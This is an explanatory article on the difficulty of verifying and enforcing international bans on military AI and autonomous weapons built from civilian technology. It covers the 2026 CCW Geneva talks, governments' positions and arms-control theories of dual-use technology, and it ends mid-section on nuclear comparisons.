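# Enforcing bans on military AI built from civilian technology

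## What would it take to enforce a ban on military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop or use. Most of it is not directly involved in firing weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that when the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views, they named intelligence analysis, command and control, cyber defence, logistics, training and peacekeeping among its uses. Proposals for a ban concentrate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but a conference there in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference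 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Even if governments agreed on a ban, it might not hold, because AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. For example, an army that wants a better weapon can start from software written to sort holiday photographs.

A ban would take both verification and enforcement. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that programmers use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected. Enforcement has a narrow and a broad meaning. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, uses the narrow one, which is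 coercion by the UN Security Council through political pressure, sanctions or military force. The Council has seldom done this for arms treaties, so the broad meaning is more useful. It covers everything that makes breaking a rule worse for a party than keeping it, including finding the breach and tracing it to whoever is responsible.

Negotiators also have to decide which stages of a weapon's life to ban. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list research, development, production, fielding and use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, include testing, and some treaties also cover possession and transfer. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but not their manufacture. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer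 space and under water. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use. The choice affects enforcement because it determines what evidence a breach leaves. Inspectors can visit a building where a banned stockpile is kept, but if a treaty bans only use, states can keep the weapon and the first proof of a violation may be an attack.

### Who builds AI, and whom a treaty binds

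Companies do nearly all publicly visible AI development. They built 87 of 95 notable AI models from 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities built one on their own and five jointly with companies. Any government models would have to be among the remaining two, which are classed as "other", but the chart of the year's producers shows no ministry, army or state laboratory. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together built 42 of the 95.

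The numbers come from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it improves on the state of the art, is highly cited, has over a million monthly users, is historically significant, or cost more than a million dollars to train. A secret military model could meet the cost criterion and still be missing from the list for years because Epoch AI hadn't heard of it. "Notable" is also a looser label than "frontier model", the usual term for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Still, a great deal of secret work would be needed to reverse a ratio of 87 to 2.

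Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI, a contrast that Fujimoto and Benz take from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Treaties bind states, so a government that signs an AI treaty must then control firms and researchers who did not sign it, while a government that signed a nuclear treaty was promising to restrain its own arsenal.

Treaties have an established way to reach people and companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit them from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that not every treaty requires this. Such laws must also be enforced, and in a report for the United Nations (2007), a panel of government experts warned that some states have serious trouble controlling individuals and private bodies on their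 territory.

### The model, the weapon and the attack

When a company's AI model ends up in an army's weapon, a contractor has often put it there. In a hypothetical case, a software company trains an image-recognition model that civilian customers use to count cars and inspect roofs. An army owns armed drones that pilots steer from the ground by video link. A defence contractor obtains the model, retrains it on pictures of military vehicles, loads it onto a drone's computer and connects its output to the steering and the weapon release. The drone looks the same from the outside and a pilot can still fly it by hand, but flipping a switch now makes it pick a target and attack it unaided.

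The early steps have already occurred in war. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) reports that Ukraine has used computer vision to scan drone footage and track Russian troop movements. It also notes that commercial developers know their products might have military uses but do not design with those uses in mind. Scanning footage helps a person decide, whereas the contractor's last step, connecting the software to the weapon, makes the drone autonomous.

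A ban could attach to the company's model, to the modified drone, or to the attack.

One advantage of controlling general models is that so few companies make the leading ones. But a model that can find tanks is mostly used for civilian tasks such as counting cars, and a restriction strict enough to stop a military contractor would also restrict every roof inspector who uses it. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think that banning all of it would be like nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization." Another obstacle is institutional, because the UN handles civilian and military AI separately. Bruun and colleagues note that its new scientific panel on AI and its new dialogue on AI governance have mandates for non-military uses only. A rule that restricted civilian models to limit military use would cross that division.

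Most arms treaties apply to the weapon itself. Under such a rule, the software company could carry on as before, and the contractor would be the first to break it. But the forbidden drone and the permitted one differ only in their software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that outsiders can see and that are difficult to change, such as size, weight and payload. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. That would be far easier to check, but armies would also lose the piloted drones that nobody set out to ban, and it is hard to imagine an army that relies on those drones agreeing to this.

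The last option is to keep the drone legal but forbid letting it choose targets. This comes closest to what campaigners mean by human control, which is the human judgment and power over an attack that a rule requires. It also suits the many governments that, in the Secretary-General's survey, wanted rules based on how armies use AI rather than on the technology itself. Its weakness is that there is nothing unlawful to find in peacetime. Evidence of a violation is available only after an attack, in the wreckage or in the attacker's own files.

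### Four requirements

Whatever the ban applies to, enforcing it requires a clear definition of what is prohibited, a way to detect violations, a way to identify the state responsible, and a response that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied.

Enforcing a ban would take a clear line between what is banned and what is allowed. If challenged about the modified drone, the army would call it a remotely piloted aircraft with a tracking aid. Whether that excuse holds depends on the ban's wording. A ban on possessing the capability would cover the drone while it sits in a hangar, but a ban on using it would not. Bruun and colleagues report a disagreement in Geneva over how to define an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore want to define it as one that identifies, selects and engages targets, while Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others object that "identify" may narrow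 the definition too far. If the pilot spots a convoy and the software only chooses which truck to hit, the army could argue under the first definition that a human did the identifying, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans on weapons have generally had better wartime compliance than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Complete bans are also easier to check. The negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty settled on zero missiles partly because any missile found would then be a violation. A ban on military AI cannot be complete in this way, because armies will go on using AI for logistics and maps, so it has to allow some military uses and prohibit others.

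**Detection.** Software is harder to inspect than the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for the drone. Mittelsteadt writes that AI runs invisibly and has no standard set of parts that would reveal it. Even an engineer who is free to read machine-learned code may not understand it, and armies have every reason to refuse that access. If an inspector did read the code and found it clean, the army could still install the contractor's version after the inspector left.

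The usual standard for how good detection has to be comes from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, whom Mittelsteadt quotes. Nitze considered verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The deputy director of central intelligence described much the same test to senators during the debate on ratifying the INF Treaty, in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The standard is forgiving in one respect, since it lets small violations go undetected, such as a single modified drone that would not alter the balance between two armies.

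Detecting violations in time is much harder. A state that cheats on a missile treaty has to build missiles, which gives its rivals a long time to notice, whereas a state that already owns ten thousand piloted drones only has to copy a file. It could go from a trivial violation to a significant one overnight, so inspectors who wait for the modified fleet to appear will probably be too late. They would have to catch the preparations, such as retraining the model or test flights. Those happen on a small scale and partly on civilian premises, and the United Nations panel cautioned that violations involving dual-use items may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit.

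Nitze's standard is also better suited to a bargain between rivals who fear losing a war than to protecting civilians. Many opponents of autonomous weapons are worried about civilians, and they would consider a single machine-chosen strike on a bus a serious breach even though it doesn't shift the military balance. A ban that met Nitze's standard could therefore still fail to provide the protection they campaigned for.

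Imperfect inspection still has value, because a government that cannot tell whether its cheating will be detected has some reason not to cheat. Mittelsteadt, UNIDIR and VERTIC all count this uncertainty as a benefit, even where detection is far from guaranteed.

**Attribution.** Suppose the drone destroys a convoy and the victims recover the wreck. They need to show whose drone it was, that the software chose the target, and that a state is answerable. The army can contest each point by saying that rebels captured the drone, that a pilot chose the target, or that the contractor added the feature without telling anyone. It can also accuse the victims of inventing the story, sometimes correctly. UNIDIR and VERTIC want any compliance process to separate genuine allegations from politically motivated ones, and deliberate breaches from accidents. Under a duty like Article VII of the Chemical Weapons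 Convention, a state that had promised to restrain its contractors could not answer a charge just by blaming one, though it might still succeed by arguing that it tried to restrain them.

**The penalty for breaking a ban would have to outweigh the benefit.** Other governments can protest, recall ambassadors, suspend aid or military cooperation, impose sanctions, or go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. UNIDIR and VERTIC judge that economic sanctions usually work too slowly in arms control and that force is a rare last resort. Their survey of the major treaties lists no enforcement provision for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1981 treaty under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place.

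A little arithmetic shows how these requirements depend on one another. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *C* what the response costs it, and *p* the chance that others detect the breach, trace it to that state and then act. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If each of the three steps has an even chance of following from the one before, *p* is one in eight, and the penalty must be more than eight times the violator's gain. These numbers are invented, and no government could supply real ones, but the chances multiply whatever their values, so severe penalties do little if nobody can show who chose the target. If it is unclear what the ban covers, every step becomes less likely, because the accused state's friends can always say that there was no breach. Nitze's standard addresses the violator's gain, *G*. Rivals who learn of the modified drones early enough to field a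 defence against them reduce *G* and may not need to punish anyone. This avoids the Security Council veto, but it requires early warning, which software makes hard to get.

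## What have governments agreed so far?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The latest attempt to start negotiating one failed on 21 November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. JURIST reports that they will decide only after the drafting is done whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. For now, the decision does not limit any weapons or appoint anyone to check them.

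International humanitarian law, the rules on how wars may be fought, already applies to autonomous weapons and forbids using them in indiscriminate attacks. Even the governments most opposed to a treaty accept that the law applies. Governments in Geneva disagree about whether it is enough.

### How the mandate shrank

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the talks in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A clear majority of states still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes what happened to the proposal over the next few days.

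By Thursday evening all the draft's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority agreed to replace the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption as well. Under the text at about two in the morning, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

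The need for consensus put more pressure to compromise on the majority than on Russia and the United States. If the conference had ended without a decision, the existing law, which both countries say is sufficient, would have stayed in place and the majority would have gained nothing, so the majority kept making concessions. It will face the same pressure in 2028, when the parties have to decide, again by consensus, the legal force of whatever the experts produce.

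The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, was more hopeful. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him as expecting the experts to work out which weapons humanitarian law allows states to forbid and which they can only regulate. If they do, the subject of the deleted phrase will come up again during drafting, although Russia can object to it there too.

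Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold concludes that they now have to, but not all of them want to. South Africa, which asked for a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the subject elsewhere because splitting it among several forums could deepen the divisions between states. Singapore thought any binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build and operate autonomous weapons stayed out.

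### What the experts had already agreed

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The core of the report is a "set of elements" for a future instrument, which the group agreed "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, and 26 governments responded. Their speeches are in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

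The group agreed on a working definition after years of failing to do so. Hours before the report was adopted, the chair read out how the definition should be understood, according to another United Nations transcript. It depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on those. The army therefore could not avoid the definition by calling the converted drone in the earlier example a piloted aircraft.

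The definition has an exception, though, for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked. The chair's example was a particular formation that those people had identified. If they give the weapon only a category of target and it decides which objects to hit, the definition covers it. The exception gives the army in the example a new excuse. When its pilot points out a convoy and the software chooses the truck, the army can say that the convoy was a specific group, so the weapon falls outside the definition. The excuse would fail if the same software could also search a valley for trucks unaided, but an outsider would need to know what the software can do to show that.

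Most governments in the talks favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the rest. France and Spain said in September that the report follows this approach, but Cuba complained that the text left it out. Both sides may have a point, because the report keeps the two-tier structure but drops much of its content. Brazil told the meeting that clear language on prohibitions in earlier drafts had been diluted, and that the final version did not even recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

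The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for humanitarian law and attends the talks as an observer, wants to expand both tiers. It would add autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably to the first tier. According to ICRC (2026), the second would limit the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are used, unlike a house that becomes a target because soldiers are firing from it. The ICRC's representative regretted that the report mostly restates general legal principles and gives little operational guidance to those who build and use the weapons.

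The choice between these versions greatly affects enforcement. If a treaty forbids only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, the government that owns each weapon will be the first to judge whether it can comply. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply. Investigators would still have to show that a machine chose the victim, but they would not have to argue about whether the weapon could attack lawfully in other circumstances.

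**Human control.** In March 2026 the draft asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. The qualifier "context appropriate" makes sense because a single rule on how closely a person must supervise would suit some weapons badly. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea has seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a drone searching for vehicles in a city has more time and can do far more harm.

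The final report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and lists some measures for achieving it. Italy noted that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not call for constant direct human control. Russia also considers human control important, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Under that approach, an army could set its own standard and then report that it had met it. The Pentagon already has its own standard in its directive on autonomy in weapons.

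### What the report leaves out

The adopted report dropped several provisions that would have helped with enforcement. Brazil said that every earlier draft had called for autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable and for their use to be traceable, but that the final one did not. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards what a system did and on whose orders. Without that requirement, an army accused of letting a machine choose a target may have no records to show, and it will not have broken any rule by failing to keep them.

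Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified systems. States carry out a legal review before they adopt a new weapon, to check whether its use would be lawful. The converted drone shows why a second review matters. Its first review would have covered an aircraft that a pilot steers, because the contractor's software was added later. Norway regretted the absence of another safeguard, a requirement that a human authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

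Accounts differ on why these provisions were dropped. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and hoped to return to the question. Austria said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Both accounts can be true, since late proposals leave less time to reach agreement.

The chair's presentation of the report mainly covered the definition, humanitarian law, control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. It did not mention inspectors, a duty to submit data or a body to hear complaints. The English interpretation of France's speech listed "verification measures" among the report's contents but did not describe any. The phrase may be a translation problem, because the French word *contrôle* often means checking, and it appears where other speakers listed human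 control.

Each government is responsible for whatever checking there is. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided for national legal reviews and a voluntary exchange of practice. Türkiye understands the final report to mean that each state conducts the reviews according to its own obligations. It also insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, which are some of the first things an inspector would want to see.

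The governments that want a treaty did not ask for inspections either. At the September meeting they asked for prohibitions, traceability, better legal reviews and clearer accountability. A binding treaty with those provisions would make more conduct unlawful and leave better records of it. But it would still depend on each army's account of its own conduct unless negotiators added independent checks, which nobody at that meeting proposed.

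### Who wants a treaty, and who does not

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, as reported by Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The coalition counts only about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Its totals for more specific commitments are lower. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) found just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 are parties to the CCW, barely more than half of the convention's members, all of which must agree to reach consensus.

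Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty in November. They argue that existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria fears that without a treaty, each government will interpret the law in its own way, and New Zealand argues that a treaty would give governments common obligations and last longer than informal guidance. The Red Cross agrees, and regards the gaps in the September report as a reason to begin negotiating rather than to delay.

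The United States set out its objections in a working paper of 4 November, summarised by Edwards, and proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules sooner, update them more easily, and avoid having different rules for countries that ratify a treaty and those that do not. It also denied that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and argued that they can reduce the danger to civilians if used properly.

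The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with the American timetable, since the treaty's supporters were offering to finish in one or two years. The worry about separate sets of rules is more serious, because a protocol would bind only the states that accept it, and those with the most advanced weapons are the most likely to refuse. As for civilians, an autonomous weapon may well be more accurate than an artillery shell in some circumstances. That is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, which the two-tier approach does not do, but a weaker one against restricting how armies use them.

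**Russia** sees no convincing case for new restrictions and, like the United States, believes that autonomous weapons can make war less harmful to civilians. It wants the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. At the November conference, its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

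**China** has said much less. In September it welcomed the report, supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and called for a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but only those that met several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban in good faith and give up almost nothing that its army is likely to build.

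**India** asked for more time to deliberate. It does not want rules that stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research and peaceful uses, and it noted that states face different security conditions. India's position comes closer to the problem of dual-use technology than the American or Russian argument does. India was willing to let governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. **Israel** offered to continue discussions and stressed that the September report does not settle what kind of instrument will follow.

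European states differ on whether to negotiate a binding instrument. Austria, Ireland and Norway wanted to begin negotiations toward one. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, but would accept one that combines legal obligations with political commitments. France was ready to negotiate, but was equally willing to accept a mandate that everyone could support. Germany called for work on a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding. The United Kingdom avoided the question and asked for a way forward that would have broad support and preserve the consensus.

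### Declarations and summits

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. In November 2025 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had supported a similar text the year before. Such resolutions do not oblige states to change their weapons, but the Assembly can use one to convene treaty negotiations outside the CCW.

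Other agreements cover military AI more broadly. The best known come from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number endorsed the text from the 2024 Seoul summit, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. None of the three texts is binding. They are requests for governments to keep humans responsible for the use of AI, test their systems and train the people who operate them, and each government decides for itself whether it has done so.

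At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Governments that endorse it agree to hold legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and make sure that operators can switch off a system that does not work as intended. These commitments are more specific than those in the summit texts, and outsiders with enough access could check some of them, but the declaration does not give them that access. Its first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 dropped the passage.

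The nuclear commitment reappeared a year later, in November 2024, when Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting. It is a political statement with no way to check compliance, and it covers only that decision. A computer could still recommend a nuclear strike, or supply the warning that prompts one, as long as a person gave the order.

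The 2026 version is broader, but the evidence for it is weaker. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In its account, China spoke of AI remaining "always under human control", which refers to AI in general. Even if both leaders said what Bessent reported, being "involved" is a low standard, because an officer who launches a hundred drones and lets them find their own targets would meet it.

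## Why is civilian technology hard to cover with an arms treaty?

No government at the September meeting in Geneva asked for inspectors. States seldom agree to limit their weapons, and even when they do, they often prefer to check on each other with satellites and spies rather than inspectors. One explanation is that inspections reveal far more to a rival than whether a state is complying.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. If two rivals each build a hundred tanks, neither gains on the other and both are poorer, so both should prefer a deal to build none. Fear of secret cheating is one reason they don't make such a deal, but Coe and Vaynman think it can't be the full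 explanation, since a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in. States have reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns what else is there and how to attack it.

Their model has two states. One can arm in secret at a cost *k*, and in each period its effort succeeds with probability *λ*. The other keeps watch, and if the effort fails, it detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Success gives the cheat away too, but by then it has the weapon. *S* is what the two sides together save by keeping their deal instead of fighting or racing to arm, and *G* is what the cheat gains from the new weapon compared with being caught and punished. Leaving aside a discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating only if

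(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the watching state could offer for compliance, and the term in brackets is the chance that a state that cheats loses that reward.

In an invented example, *S* is 10, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If secret arming has a one-in-twenty chance of success in each period, the watching state must detect about 37 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is one in ten, it must detect about 89 per cent. Technology that a state can convert quickly from civilian use raises *λ*, so it needs much closer watching. It also lowers *τ*, because a satellite photograph of a factory may not show what the factory is for.

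Letting inspectors in raises *τ* again, but it also improves the watching state's prospects in a war. Beyond some level of access, that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman therefore derive a minimum level of openness, below which cheating is worthwhile, and a maximum, above which openness is dangerous. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If satellites and spies can provide the minimum by themselves, inspections are unnecessary.

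Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had strong reasons to prove it. But the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was then helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime. That is hard to know, since a government already backing coups might have found other grounds for war, but the case shows how a state with no active weapons programmes can appear to be hiding them.

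The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild at sites owned by civilian firms with no role in security, and severe at weapons factories and military bases. It may therefore be mild where civilian companies build AI, but probably not in the drone example, where the banned step takes place at a defence contractor or on the army's own premises.

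### Two properties of a technology

Every modern arms control deal limits something that has civilian uses, so dual use alone does not prevent agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology determine how bad the trade-off will be.

**Distinguishability** is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. Vaynman and Volpe divide it into four attributes. The first is physical difference. A battleship has armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, whereas some germs with both peaceful and military uses are too small to see. The second is the development pathway, meaning whether the military version needs its own equipment and production methods. The third is the deployment pattern. By the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in underground silos and launched their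 space rockets from open pads, which made them easy to tell apart. The fourth is conversion speed, because a slow conversion gives other states longer to notice it.

**Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much an inspection reveals. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, and they score military and civilian integration separately. In their example, inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't building armed drones. The visit would also show a rival how many military drones the country could produce in a war, which buildings to bomb to stop production, and perhaps how to copy a valuable power system.

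Putting the two properties together gives four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring, and it reveals little. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Modest prospects: inspections reveal a lot, but states can often do without them or restrict them. Examples: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

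### The record of 24 weapon technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or to carry one. They worked from existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed character over time. Drones, for example, have one episode before 2006 and another from that year, when American regulators issued the first licence for commercial drones. For each episode they scored the two properties, recorded whether states had reached an agreement, and searched the historical record for signs that worries about detection or disclosure had shaped the outcome.

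Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced a new agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. *Dual Use Deception* rates 23 of all 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

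That score slightly overstates the support, because the same two researchers defined the properties, scored them and judged the outcomes. In the two combinations with "modest prospects", success and failure can both count as support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts because states accepted inspections, and a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers counts because the Soviet Union refused them. Five episodes are also a small sample for calling a zone dead. For motor vehicles, the summary lists no proposal, not even a failed one, so states may never have wanted a treaty.

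A more persuasive comparison keeps the politics roughly constant and varies the technology. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union held three unsuccessful rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, although the same two governments signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so each side suspected the other's civilian programme. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could "create an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. The administration was describing the trade-off between verification and secrecy decades before anyone had a theory about it.

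### A drone and a planning model

Drones were once easy to classify because hardly any civilian ones existed. In their article's appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate drones after 2006 as low on all four attributes of distinguishability, although they note that some advanced models remained purely military. Civilian and military drones began to look alike, and armies drew on commercial designs. Both kinds tracked, patrolled and carried loads. Conversion took few changes. In 2006, for example, American agencies removed the weapons and advanced sensors from the Predator, a military drone, and used it for domestic surveillance and disaster relief.

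The army's converted drone is an even harder case. Its weapons distinguish it from a roof inspector's drone, but a ban on autonomous weapons has to distinguish it from a piloted military drone. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about separating military from civilian use, but their four attributes still apply. The two military drones look the same, and a switch turns one into the other. The army could do most of the same development work to build a permitted tracking aid, and both drones are kept in the same hangars and fly the same missions.

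Integration is also high, which puts the converted drone in the dead zone. Software that recognises trucks is as useful for surveillance as for attack, so an inspector who could read it would learn what the army's cameras can spot and perhaps how to fool them.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the theory to general-purpose models, such as a frontier model that an army uses to plan operations. These models have almost no physical features to observe, since the same data centre can simulate the climate or a military campaign. Civilian and military development also overlap, because a model that a company has adapted to organise deliveries can be adapted again to supply an army. The models are easy to convert because they can do many things without being rebuilt, which is also why they sell well.

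An outsider has the best chance of noticing a difference at deployment. Armies often use these models through special products, such as Donovan and AIP, which Hickey says were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. Hickey also argues that clear company policies on who may use a model, and for what, would make military use easier to recognise. But a published contract shows only that an army has bought a planning tool, not whether officers are using it to schedule fuel deliveries or to choose targets. The planning model is also in the dead zone, with even higher integration than the drone because so many civilian and military offices use the same model.

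Hickey notes that AI can sort through large amounts of information and might help analysts tell civilian from military activity. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that would raise *τ* without admitting inspectors. But AI also makes false information easier to produce, and Hickey does not say which effect will be larger.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because any signs of military use will be hidden in source code that states won't show each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, draws on both theories and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

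For the planning model, however, that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes components, support systems and technologies that improve other weapons, so it excludes planning models. The appendix scores a few of the excluded technologies, such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers, and all three come out as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaties limit them, but Vaynman and Volpe reasonably don't count them as support for the theory, because states had little reason to want such limits. Their record therefore includes failed attempts to control drones, but no real test of what happens when states want to restrict something like electricity.

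They propose to get around the dead zone by regulating how states use a technology rather than whether they possess it, although other states could then respond only after the damage. Lamberth and Scharre have a similar idea. Their example is rules on how autonomous warships behave near other vessels, which could work because any nearby crew could observe that behavior. The approach works less well for the drone, since a strike may leave the same crater whether a pilot ordered it or software chose it.

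### Why nuclear inspections were easier to accept

Fujimoto and Benz report that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew two contrasts between AI and nuclear weapons besides the leading role of private companies. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that require large plants, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Nuclear weapons also evolved over decades, whereas AI develops so fast that it may have changed before negotiators finish.

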